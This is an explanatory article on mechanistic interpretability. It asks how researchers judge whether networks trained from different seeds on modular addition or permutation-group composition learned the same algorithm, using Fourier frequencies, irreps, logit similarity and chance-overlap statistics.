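# How to Tell Whether Two Networks Trained on the Same Algorithmic Task Learned the Same Algorithm

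## What is being compared when two networks learn the same task?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to recover the procedure a trained neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs, based on its weights and internal activity. Much of the most detailed work is on very small networks and very small mathematical tasks, where a researcher can run the network on every possible input and knows the right answer to each. Adding whole numbers modulo p is the best known of these tasks, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) still treats it as a canonical setting, more than four years after the first experiments.

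A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and, in some studies, which examples go into the training set. If a researcher trains a second network and changes only the seed, it will normally reach near-perfect accuracy like the first, but with quite different weights. The question is whether the two networks have learned the same algorithm.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains why the answer matters beyond arithmetic. If networks trained on similar tasks converge on the same solution, then findings from a careful study of one small network apply to others, possibly including large ones in practical use. If they don't, such studies yield some general principles at best, and researchers would do better to build automated tools for interpreting the networks they care about.

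### The two tasks

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must predict (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, the answer for 3 and 5 is 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves remainder 1. The modulus p is usually prime. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs.

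The other task, group composition, generalises this one. The network receives two elements of a group and has to predict their product. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, called their product. It has an identity element that changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and moving the brackets in a product doesn't change the result. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 under addition mod p form a group, the cyclic group C_p. The permutations of five objects form another, called S_5, with 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements. The product ab of two permutations means carrying out b first and then a. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. For S_5, the network can be given 120 × 120 = 14,400 different ordered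 pairs.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) presented each element to the network as a separate abstract symbol, never as a number in decimal notation or a permutation written as a rearranged list. The network had to learn each symbol's properties from the equations that contain it. Tasks that look different to a person can therefore be the same task for the network. For example, renaming the symbols turns the table for addition mod 96 into the table for multiplication of the non-zero numbers mod 97, and Power and colleagues point out that the network cannot distinguish the two tasks.

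### The two networks

Most of the work uses one of two architectures. The one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues takes the sequence "a b =" as its input. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then bring information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that can depend on the inputs. Each neuron in a layer of 512 then computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output matrices turn the neurons' activity into p scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

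Chughtai and colleagues dropped the attention heads for their main experiments. Their network has one embedding for the left element and a separate one for the right, because ab and ba can differ; a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons; and an unembedding matrix that produces one logit per group element. Two later teams trained this same architecture on the same task: Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Wu and colleagues observe that the whole network collapses into one short formula. In slightly simplified notation,

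logit(c) = Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · ReLU(lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b)) + bias(c),

where the sum runs over the neurons. Neuron i is nothing more than three lists of numbers: lᵢ gives its response to each possible left element, rᵢ its response to each right element, and uᵢ the amount by which it raises or lowers each answer. For S_5 and 128 neurons that is 384 lists of 120 numbers. Anything one might want to say about the algorithm has to be somewhere in those lists.

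Researchers train these networks on part of the table (30 per cent of the pairs in Nanda and colleagues' main run, 40 per cent in Chughtai and colleagues') and test them on the rest. Training often shows grokking, in which a network answers the training questions perfectly early on but begins to answer the others correctly only much later, sometimes suddenly. In one of Power and colleagues' runs on division mod 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within a thousand steps, while accuracy on unseen questions took close to a million steps to reach that level.

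### Frequencies, and one sum by hand

The numbers mod p fit on a circle, since after p − 1 the count returns to 0. A frequency is a whole number k that labels the two waves cos(2πkx/p) and sin(2πkx/p). As x goes from 0 to p − 1, the point with those two coordinates travels k times around the circle. The frequencies k and p − k count as one, because they have the same cosine wave and their sine waves differ only in sign. That leaves three frequencies for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

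Waves are useful for modular addition because cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) reaches its maximum when a + b − c is a multiple of p. For a prime p that happens for exactly one candidate c, the right answer. A network can therefore solve the task by giving each candidate c the logit 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), or a sum of such terms over several values of k. (The factor 2 is a convention whose origin appears below.) Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, where the right answer is 1:

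| Candidate c | k = 1 alone | k = 2 alone | k = 1 and k = 2 summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | −0.45 | 0.80 |
| **1** | **2.00** | **2.00** | **4.00** |
| 2 | 1.25 | −0.45 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −2.25 |
| 4 | −1.80 | 1.25 | −0.55 |
| 5 | −1.80 | 1.25 | −0.55 |
| 6 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −2.25 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours 0 and 2 are close behind. The margin between the right answer and the best wrong one is about 0.75. Adding k = 2 raises the margin to about 3.2, because both waves peak at the right answer, while elsewhere a high value of one tends to coincide with a low value of the other.

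The column for k = 2 alone has the same winner and margin as the column for k = 1, but its runners-up are 4 and 5 instead of 0 and 2. The winner and margin also match for sums other than 3 + 5, because the logits depend on a and b only through a + b − c. A network built on k = 1 and a network built on k = 2 would therefore agree on all 49 questions mod 7.

Margins matter because training rewards the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, not merely getting the answer right. The softmax function computes this probability by exponentiating the logits and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the example, the right answer gets a probability of about 46 per cent from k = 1 alone and about 90 per cent from the two frequencies together. A single wave does far worse with a larger modulus, because neighbouring numbers lie closer together on the circle. At p = 113 its margin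 is only about 0.003. A network could compensate by greatly scaling up all its logits, but that takes large weights, and training usually includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, note that single-frequency solutions occur only rarely in training, and attribute this to their poor margins.

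### Irreps and characters

The 120 permutations in S_5 do not compose like rotations of a circle, so irreducible representations, or irreps, take the place of frequencies. A representation of a group assigns a square matrix to each element so that the matrix of ab is the matrix of a times the matrix of b. Some representations split into smaller blocks that never mix, and the irreps are those that cannot be split.

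For example, one irrep of the cyclic group C_7 assigns to each number x the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by x sevenths of a full turn. Rotating by three sevenths and then by five sevenths is the same as rotating by one seventh, just as 3 + 5 = 1 in the table. Rotating by kx sevenths instead gives the irrep for frequency k. So for the numbers mod p, frequencies and irreps are the same thing, except for the trivial irrep, which assigns 1 to every number and is of no use to a network.

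A character is the trace of an irrep's matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) as a function of the group element. The matrix of a rotation by θ has cos θ twice on its diagonal, so its character is 2cos θ. The entries in the table are characters of the element a + b − c, which is why they have a factor of 2. The same method works for any finite group if the logit for c is the character of abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. Chughtai and colleagues prove that the trace of a d-dimensional irrep is at most d and equals d only where the matrix is the identity. When c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity element, so the logit is at its maximum.

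S_5 has six irreps besides the trivial one. The sign irrep is one-dimensional and gives +1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The standard irrep is four-dimensional. It comes from writing each permutation as a 5 × 5 matrix that shuffles five coordinates, then removing the direction that no shuffle affects, in which all five coordinates are equal. Its character is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. This is 4 for the identity and at most 2 for any other permutation, a value reached by a single swap, so a network that used only the standard irrep would have a margin of 2.

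The sign irrep alone could not solve the task, because it gives the same value to all 60 even permutations. But adding its character to the other one raises the margin from 2 to 3, since the sum is 5 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other. Adding a second frequency raised the margin mod 7 in much the same way.

### Cosets

The same networks can also be described in terms of cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset, called a left coset if the fixed element is on the left and a right coset if it is on the right. McCracken and colleagues give the example of the numbers mod 6, where the subgroup {0, 3} has the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Knowing which coset contains the answer narrows it to two possibilities. This does not help when p is prime, because the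 only subgroups of C_p are the identity alone and the whole group.

Permutation groups have many subgroups, whose left and right cosets usually differ. Stander and colleagues give an example from S_4, the permutations of four objects. The six permutations that leave object 4 in the fourth place form a subgroup. Applying any of them and then swapping the first and fourth places always puts object 4 in the first place, and the six results form a left coset. Making the swap before applying the subgroup's permutation always puts object 1 in the fourth place, and those results form a right coset. Each coset corresponds to a statement about where one object goes, and enough such statements identify a single permutation.

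The vocabularies of irreps and cosets overlap. The even permutations in S_5 form a subgroup, and the sign irrep is +1 on this subgroup and −1 on its other coset. A neuron that responds to the sign of a permutation can therefore be described equally well in terms of irreps or cosets.

### Levels at which two networks can agree

"The same algorithm" can mean several things, and two networks may agree in one sense but not in another. The weakest form of agreement is that both networks predict the same c for every pair a, b. Agreement in the full logit function is much stronger because it also covers the score of every wrong answer. For p = 113, that means comparing about 1.4 million logits instead of 12,769 predictions. Adding a constant to all the logits for one question doesn't change the probabilities, so a fair comparison ignores such constants. The networks with k = 1 and k = 2 in the example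 give the same answers but have different logit functions.

The next thing to compare is the set of features, here the frequencies or irreps that each network uses. A network that uses five of the 56 frequencies mod 113 has about 3.8 million possible sets, so two seeds would hardly ever arrive at the same one by chance. This difference between seeds can disappear when the networks are wide enough to use every feature. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a network with 1,024 neurons for a group of only 15 elements, in which every frequency occupies nearly the same number of neurons.

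Two networks may also share features but combine them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of adding on a circle. The clock multiplies waves to add the angles of a and b. The pizza averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint. Both start with the numbers laid out on a circle, so a list of frequencies would not distinguish them. Two networks can also both use the clock but with different frequencies, so the features and the way they are combined have to be compared separately.

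The strictest comparison is of the weights themselves, but requiring them to be identical is too strict, because different weights can give the same network. In the formula for the one-hidden-layer network, the order of the neurons in the sum is arbitrary, and multiplying lᵢ and rᵢ by the same positive number while dividing uᵢ by it leaves the output unchanged. Each embedding also acts only through its product with the next matrix, so infinitely many pairs of matrices give an identical network. Weights should therefore count as matching if they differ only by changes of this kind. Two networks whose weights match in this sense agree in everything else too, but we should not expect such a match between networks trained from different seeds.

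It is not obvious where in this series the word "algorithm" belongs. McCracken and colleagues use it for an abstract template that leaves the details open. They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a set of linked points, which is the same method whether the program keeps its data in a queue or a linked list. By that usage, a clock and a pizza could be one algorithm, though Zhong and colleagues call them two. The disagreement in this literature is partly about what networks do and partly about how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover.

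### Strong and weak universality

The claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar things is called the universality hypothesis. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. A circuit is a set of closely linked features and the weights that connect them. Weak universality holds that all the models share common principles, but each implements them with features and circuits that are somewhat arbitrary. For group composition, they take the features to be irreps and the circuits to be the exact way the weights manipulate them. They concluded in favour of the weak form and against the strong.

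Under these definitions, strong universality is easier to refute than weak universality, because two seeds with different key frequencies are enough to refute it, whatever else they have in common. Weak universality fails only if some network falls outside the family of circuits that the researcher has described, so how strong a claim it is depends on how narrowly the researcher defines that family. For example, a network could violate the claim that every network uses some set of characters, but the claim that every network exploits the structure of the group is so broad that it excludes almost nothing.

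### Why right answers do not decide the matter

In most of machine learning, two models that work differently can be expected to make different mistakes, which a large enough test will expose. That doesn't work here, because there are finitely many questions, each with one right answer, and the trained networks get about 100 per cent of them right. Two networks with perfect accuracy agree on every possible input, and a plain table with 14,400 entries would agree with them too. Even at 99.9 per cent accuracy on the 12,769 sums mod 113, each network would make only about thirteen errors, which provide little evidence for comparing them.

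A network that trained on 30 per cent of the table and fills in the rest correctly cannot have merely stored its training examples. It must have found some regularity, but we can't tell from its answers which one. Wu and colleagues make the related point that we can verify a network's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input, without understanding its mechanism.

Stander and colleagues copied the experimental set-up that Chughtai and colleagues used for S_5 and trained networks to almost perfect accuracy. The earlier study had claimed that such networks multiply the matrices of irreps, but Stander and colleagues concluded that theirs work with cosets instead. Both accounts predict the same answers for all 14,400 pairs of permutations, so the networks' answers alone cannot show which account is right.

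## How does Fourier analysis show which frequencies a network uses?

Fourier analysis rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. Every stage of a modular-addition network, from the embedding to the logits, contains lists with one entry for each number mod p, so a researcher can measure how strongly each frequency appears at each stage. Nanda and colleagues introduced this procedure for these networks, and the studies described below all use a version of it.

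### The embedding

The embedding in their main run is a matrix with 128 rows and 113 columns, one column for each number. The discrete Fourier transform compares each row with a constant list, 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves. Each comparison multiplies the row by one of these lists, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The same calculation gives zero for any two different waves, so each comparison measures only one wave's share of the row.

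For example, suppose a row for p = 7 contains the cosine wave with k = 2, whose values are 1.00, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90 and −0.22. Comparing the row with that wave gives 3.5. Comparing it with the cosine wave for k = 1 (1.00, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62) gives exactly 0.

The next step is to combine the results from the 128 rows for each wave by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. This norm measures the wave's strength across the whole embedding, regardless of which coordinates carry it. An embedding of independent random numbers has roughly the same norm at every frequency, but in the trained network only six of the 56 frequencies had a norm clearly above zero. Five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) also appeared in later parts of the network, and these are its key frequencies.

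The sixth frequency shows that a wave can be present in the embedding without affecting the answer, so the embedding alone isn't enough to show which frequencies the network uses. The sizes of the peaks are also partly arbitrary, because the matrices applied to the embedding can compensate for any rescaling of a frequency.

### From the neurons to the logits

At the output end of the network, Nanda and colleagues multiply the last two weight matrices to get the neuron-to-logit map, which has a row for each of the 113 possible answers and a column for each of the 512 neurons. Each entry is the amount by which one neuron raises or lowers one answer's logit. They then take the Fourier transform across the answers and the norm across the neurons. The map leaves out a connection that bypasses the neurons, but removing that connection did not change the network's accuracy.

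Only the five key frequencies had a significant norm in this matrix. Each has one cosine and one sine, and a matrix built from these ten waves has rank 10, whereas a matrix of this shape can have a rank as high as 113. The remainder, after subtracting the ten waves, had a norm below 0.55 per cent of the whole matrix's.

Each of the ten waves has its own weighting of the 512 neurons, which allows a sharper test. Applying a weighting to the neurons' activity gives a function of a and b. If the network adds angles, the weighting for the cosine of frequency k should give a multiple of cos(2πk(a + b)/p), which equals cos(2πka/p)cos(2πkb/p) − sin(2πka/p)sin(2πkb/p). For frequency 14, the coefficients of these two products were 44.6 and −43.6, almost equal and opposite, as the identity requires. Across all ten weightings, the expected wave explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance.

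### Activity over both inputs

A neuron's activity depends on both a and b, so it fills a table of 113 × 113 values. A two-dimensional Fourier transform writes this table as a sum of 12,769 terms, each a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b, where either wave may be a constant. Nanda and colleagues tried to reproduce each neuron's table using only the constant term and the single waves and products of one key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. They grouped these neurons by best frequency (44 neurons had k = 14, for instance), and each group's output weights contained only the sine and cosine of its frequency.

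The logits form one such table for each possible answer. After taking the norm over the answers, only twenty products were significant, four for each key frequency. As a final check, the team fitted the logits with

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over the five key frequencies. The fit has five adjustable numbers and about 1.4 million logits to match, and it explained 95 per cent of their variance. Unlike the embedding, the logits do not depend on how the network divides its scale between one matrix and the next, so this is the best place to establish which frequencies contribute to the answers.

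Later work often gives much less evidence. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of compositional arithmetic, compares one neuron's input over all operand pairs with a theoretical wave pattern of frequency 11 and reports a near-perfect match. This is good evidence that such neurons occur in the model, but we would need a count, such as 433 out of 512, to know how much of the network they make up.

### Dominant frequencies and phases

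To sort the neurons of a one-hidden-layer network, one can transform their weights directly. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* defines a list's dominant frequency as the one with the largest Fourier coefficient, apart from the constant. Since every list has a largest coefficient, even a random one, the paper adds a measure of how dominant it is:

ρ = 2|û(τ)|² / Σ|û(k)|²,

where û(k) is the coefficient at frequency k, τ is the dominant frequency, and the sum runs from 1 to p − 1. The factor 2 is there because k and p − k count as one. A pure wave has ρ = 1, while a list spread evenly over all frequencies at p = 113 has ρ = 1/56, or about 0.02.

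We also need the phase, which determines where the wave peaks. If comparing a list with the cosine gives A and comparing it with the sine gives B, the list contains a wave cos(2πkx/p + φ). The phase φ is the angle of the point (A, −B), and the wave's magnitude is proportional to √(A² + B²).

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, read off these quantities for 512 ReLU neurons trained on the full table for p = 23. Both inputs shared one set of weights. Each neuron's input and output weights followed a single cosine of the same frequency, and the output phase was twice the input phase. The reason is easiest to see if the neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU, a swap that left the trained network's accuracy perfect. Write ω for 2πk/p and φ for the input phase. Then

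[cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)]² = 2cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [1 + cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ)].

Multiplying this by an output weight cos(ωc + ψ) produces several terms, one of which is a multiple of cos(ω(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ). That term peaks at the right answer for every a and b only if ψ = 2φ. The other terms still depend on φ, but they cancel when summed over a group of neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle, as they nearly were in the trained network. When the two inputs have separate weights, the output phase should equal the sum of the two input phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* finds that this relation emerges during training in networks with 2,000 neurons at p = 113.

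Phases allow a finer comparison between seeds than frequencies do. Two networks can differ in their frequencies and individual phases but still satisfy the same relation between input and output.

All of this assumes that each neuron specialises in one frequency, which training does not guarantee. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes a single ReLU neuron that does not align with one frequency when trained on the full table without weight decay. The usual setting is very different, with hundreds of neurons and weight decay, but the counterexample means that a researcher has to check ρ, or a similar measure, in each network.

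### Comparing the frequencies of two seeds

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the settings of the main run and different seeds. The five sets of key frequencies were:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No two runs use the same set of frequencies, and the number of frequencies also varies. However, the main run shares frequency 52 with seed 3 and frequency 42 with seed 4, and seeds 1 and 3 share frequency 31. Whether these overlaps are meaningful depends on how much overlap would occur by chance.

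One shared frequency is no evidence that two seeds have converged, because this often happens by chance. Suppose that each of two networks uses five of the 56 frequencies, chosen at random. Each of the first network's frequencies has a 5/56 chance of being in the second network's set, so the average overlap is 25/56, or about 0.45. The chance of no overlap is C(51,5)/C(56,5), or about 61.5 per cent, where C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five things from n. The two networks would therefore share at least one frequency about 38.5 per cent of the time, exactly two about 5.5 per cent of the time, and three or more about 0.3 per cent of the time.

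The same calculation works for sets of other sizes, and Nanda and colleagues also list the key frequencies of five networks each for p = 53 and p = 109. Five networks make ten pairs, so we can count the shared frequencies over all ten pairs and compare the total with chance:

| Modulus | Possible frequencies | Key frequencies per network | Shared, over ten pairs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
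| 53 | 26 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 109 | 54 | 4 or 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 113 | 56 | 3 to 5 | 3 | 2.8 |

The totals are close to what independent random choices would give, but two of the networks for p = 109 have the sets {8, 14, 29, 32, 41} and {8, 13, 32, 41}, which share three frequencies. Random sets of these sizes would share three about once in 640 tries. If the choices were random, the thirty pairs in the table would have roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of including at least one overlap of three or more. This is surprising, but not enough to conclude that networks favour some frequencies.

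The expected totals in the table assume only that every frequency is equally likely to be key. This holds for a prime modulus when the starting weights and training set are random. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero factor leaves the addition task unchanged but turns any frequency into any other, and no relabelled version is more likely than another. The figures for particular overlaps, such as 38.5 per cent, also assume that all combinations of frequencies are equally likely, but training may well produce some combinations more often than others.

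The argument also requires that the two runs share only the task and the settings. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) shows that the order of the training examples can affect which frequencies a network uses. When a model received its examples in a regular, strided order, its embedding used frequency 101 and its repeated doublings (202, 404, 808 and so on), which came from the ordering. With one fixed random order, the strongest frequency was 2205, which came from that particular permutation. Two seeds that receive the same examples in the same order could therefore share frequencies for this reason alone. Order cannot explain the overlap at p = 109, because Nanda's team used all the training examples at every step.

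Starting weights also strongly influence which frequencies a network uses. He et al. analysed neurons with small starting weights and a squaring activation, and proved that frequencies compete within each neuron. The one that comes to dominate tends to start with a large magnitude and with phases already close to the required relation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* tested a similar account on 50 neurons with p = 7, running a simplified model and a real network from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified model correctly predicted it for 93 per cent of them. This influence helps explain why different seeds end with different frequencies.

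Wide networks can use every frequency, as the 512 neurons in He and colleagues' network did at p = 23. Two such networks would have identical frequency sets even by chance, so a match is not evidence that they learned the same algorithm. One has to compare the strengths of the frequencies or the logits instead.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.446 between the logits of networks trained from different seeds on the same training set, with p = 31. If each network's logits were an equal-weight sum of its key cosines, the correlation between two networks with the same number of key frequencies would equal the fraction they share, because different cosines are uncorrelated over the full table. Under this simplification, the networks share a little under half of their frequencies. But there are only 15 frequencies at p = 31, so two networks that each used seven would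 share nearly half by chance.

### Other depths, data and regularisation

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks with more layers, other moduli and other amounts of training data, and with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. They measured how concentrated each spectrum was using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all components are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few have all the strength. If five of 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest absent, the coefficient would be 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91.

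| Set-up | Runs | Key frequencies | Gini, embedding | Gini, neuron-to-logit map | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, p = 113, 40–90% of the table | 6 | 2–5 | 0.62–0.80 | 0.77–0.91 | 64–99% |
| Two layers, p = 113 | 5 | 3–5 | 0.55–0.68 | 0.71–0.80 | 84–92% |
| One layer, p = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.68–0.80 | 89–98% |
| One layer, p = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.82–0.86 | 95–99% |
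| Dropout instead of weight decay | 6 | 5–9 | 0.19–0.26 | 0.45–0.56 | 71–89% |

They concluded that every network trained with weight decay that generalised correctly used a variation of the same Fourier algorithm. The table supports the claim that a few frequencies dominate in all these networks, though the pattern is less clear in those with two layers. The dropout networks, by contrast, had embeddings that were not sparse at all, yet they answered at least 99.6 per cent of the unseen questions correctly. The team suggested that dropout requires redundancy and that these runs may have needed longer training.

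### Single numbers for a whole spectrum

Several other measures can replace the Gini coefficient. He et al. use the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier coefficients divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero, and 1/n if n coefficients have equal magnitude and the rest are zero.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) propose two measures in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. Fourier Frequency Density counts cosines and sines separately and gives the fraction of waves whose norm exceeds half that of the strongest wave of the same kind. Five equally strong frequencies out of 48 would give 5/48, or about 0.10. The Fourier Coefficient Ratio measures the balance between cosine and sine. It divides the smaller of the two norms by the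 larger for each frequency, then averages over all frequencies. A value near 1 means balance, and a low value means one kind of wave predominates.

With p = 97, the density of the embedding fell during training on addition and subtraction, while the ratio stayed high. During training on multiplication, the density stayed at 1, meaning the embedding used every frequency, and the ratio fell.

These measures are useful for tracking one network through training, but they don't show which frequencies it uses. Networks built on {2, 9, 19, 31} and {17, 32, 42, 51} could have the same Gini coefficient. A sparse spectrum also means little if the training method imposed it. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani impose sparsity with a penalty on the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and unembedding, and their networks train up to three times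 faster. Which frequencies survive the penalty may still be informative.

### Cutoffs, labels and combinations

Researchers have to decide how strong a frequency must be to count as key. Nanda and colleagues chose those with "nontrivial coefficients" in the neuron-to-logit map and gave no numerical cutoff. The choice hardly matters for most of their networks because the peaks are so clear. But for the network trained on 80 per cent of the table, they list only two frequencies, 38 and 41, which explain 64 per cent of its logit variance, even though its loss on unseen questions is tiny. Either the list is too short or the logits contain something other than the expected cosines. *Grokking Can Be Steered* avoids a cutoff by ranking the frequencies and checking, for every k from 2 to 14, that the top k matter more to accuracy than k random ones.

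A flat spectrum in the embedding also does not rule out a Fourier algorithm later in the network. Furuta and colleagues froze the embedding at its random starting values, so its spectrum could not become sparse, and the networks still learned addition, subtraction and multiplication.

The transform also depends on the order of the symbols, so the spread-out spectrum for multiplication need not mean that the network uses a different method. Apart from zero, multiplication mod 97 is addition mod 96 with the numbers renamed, and a wave in the renamed order looks nothing like a wave in the usual one. By a classical result in number theory, a matched cosine and sine in the renamed order have the same combined strength at every ordinary frequency. They also consist entirely of ordinary cosines or entirely of ordinary sines, depending on whether the renamed frequency is even or odd. A network that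 ran the addition algorithm on the renamed numbers would therefore produce a spectrum that is flat across frequencies but lopsided between cosines and sines, much like the one that Furuta and colleagues found. Their transfer experiments fit this explanation. Reusing the frozen inner layers of an addition network sped up learning of multiplication, and vice versa, whereas reusing the embedding did not help.

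Finally, a spectrum shows which frequencies a network uses but not how the network combines them. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, two of the four attention heads multiply waves in a by waves in b, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads together just amplify all five frequencies and pass them on, so the neurons form the products for 14, 41 and 42. The embedding and the neuron-to-logit map have a peak at each of the five frequencies, but the peaks don't show whether a head or the neurons formed the product. A list of frequencies also can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm.

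## How are networks compared on groups other than the numbers mod p?

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that a network could use to multiply elements of any finite group, with modular addition as a special case. To test it, they trained networks from different seeds and measured how strongly each irreducible representation (irrep), the counterpart of a frequency in modular addition, appeared in the logits, weights and neurons.

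### Multiplying matrices instead of adding angles

They call the algorithm group composition via representations. For a chosen irrep ρ, it has three steps:

1. Convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply ρ(ab) by ρ(c⁻¹) and take the trace. The result is the character of abc⁻¹, which is largest when c = ab.

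On this account, the embeddings store the matrices for step 1, the ReLU neurons carry out step 2, and the unembedding stores ρ(c⁻¹) and carries out step 3. Step 3 is easy for a network because the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), with fixed weights taken from ρ(c⁻¹). For a four-dimensional irrep, the sum has 16 terms. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add them and set negative results to zero.

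One irrep is enough to solve the task if it is faithful, meaning it assigns a different matrix to each element. In S_5, every irrep of more than one dimension is faithful. A network can also run the algorithm for several irreps at once and add the resulting logits.

For C_p, the matrix ρ(a) is a rotation by 2πka/p, and its entries are the waves that Nanda and colleagues found in the embedding. Multiplying by ρ(b) adds 2πkb/p to the angle, and multiplying by ρ(c⁻¹) subtracts 2πkc/p. The trace of the resulting rotation is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the same logit as in modular addition.

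### Comparing the logits with characters

The first measurement, logit similarity, uses only the network's outputs. A network for S_5 produces 120 × 120 × 120 = 1,728,000 logits across all questions. For each irrep, the character of abc⁻¹ gives a second list of the same length. Chughtai and colleagues subtract the average logit for each question, then compute the correlation between the two lists. They call an irrep "key" if its logit similarity is above 0.005.

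In the main S_5 network, the logit similarity was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the rest. Squaring these numbers gives each character's share of the logit variance, about 58.8 and 25.9 per cent. The shares can be added because the characters of different irreps are orthogonal, meaning that their products sum to zero over the group. For the sign and standard characters, the identity contributes 4 to this sum, the ten swaps −20, the twenty 3-cycles 20, the twenty-four 5-cycles −24, the twenty permutations that combine a 3-cycle with a swap 20, and the other 45 permutations nothing. The two characters, each scaled by one adjustable number, therefore account for 84.7 per cent of the variance across 1.7 million logits, which matches the reported 84.8 apart from rounding.

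The threshold of 0.005 is very low. It excludes noise, since independent random logits would typically give similarities of around 0.0008, but it admits irreps that explain only 0.0025 per cent of the variance. Counts of key irreps are therefore not directly comparable with Nanda and colleagues' counts of key frequencies, which came from clear peaks in the neuron-to-logit map.

### Projecting weights and neurons onto irreps

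The second measurement is taken inside the network. A d-dimensional irrep assigns a d × d matrix to each of the 120 permutations in S_5, so each of the d² positions in the matrix gives a list of 120 numbers. The linear combinations of these d² lists form a d²-dimensional subspace. The subspaces of different irreps are perpendicular, and their dimensions add up to 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120. Any embedding therefore splits into one part per irrep, just as a Fourier transform splits a list into waves.

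In an embedding of random numbers, about 13 per cent of the variance would lie in the standard irrep's subspace and less than 1 per cent in the sign irrep's. After training, the standard irrep's share was 93.0 per cent and the sign irrep's was 6.95 per cent in both embeddings. In the unembedding, the shares were 84.5 and 9.58 per cent. Nearly all the weights therefore lay in 17 of the 120 available dimensions. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard irrep, seven used only the sign irrep and two never fired.

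A neuron's activity depends on both inputs, so the team compared it with the entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab):

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

Only the ρ(ab) part is of use in step 3, and it is the smallest part of the standard neurons' activity. The sign neurons, which are simple enough to work out by hand, show why a small share need not count against the algorithm. Write s and t for the signs of a and b. One of the neurons computes ReLU(s + t), which is 2 when both signs are +1 and 0 otherwise. This is the same as (1 + s + t + st)/2. The measurement ignores the constant, so the variance divides equally between s, t and st, and st is the sign of ab. Four such neurons can isolate the product exactly:

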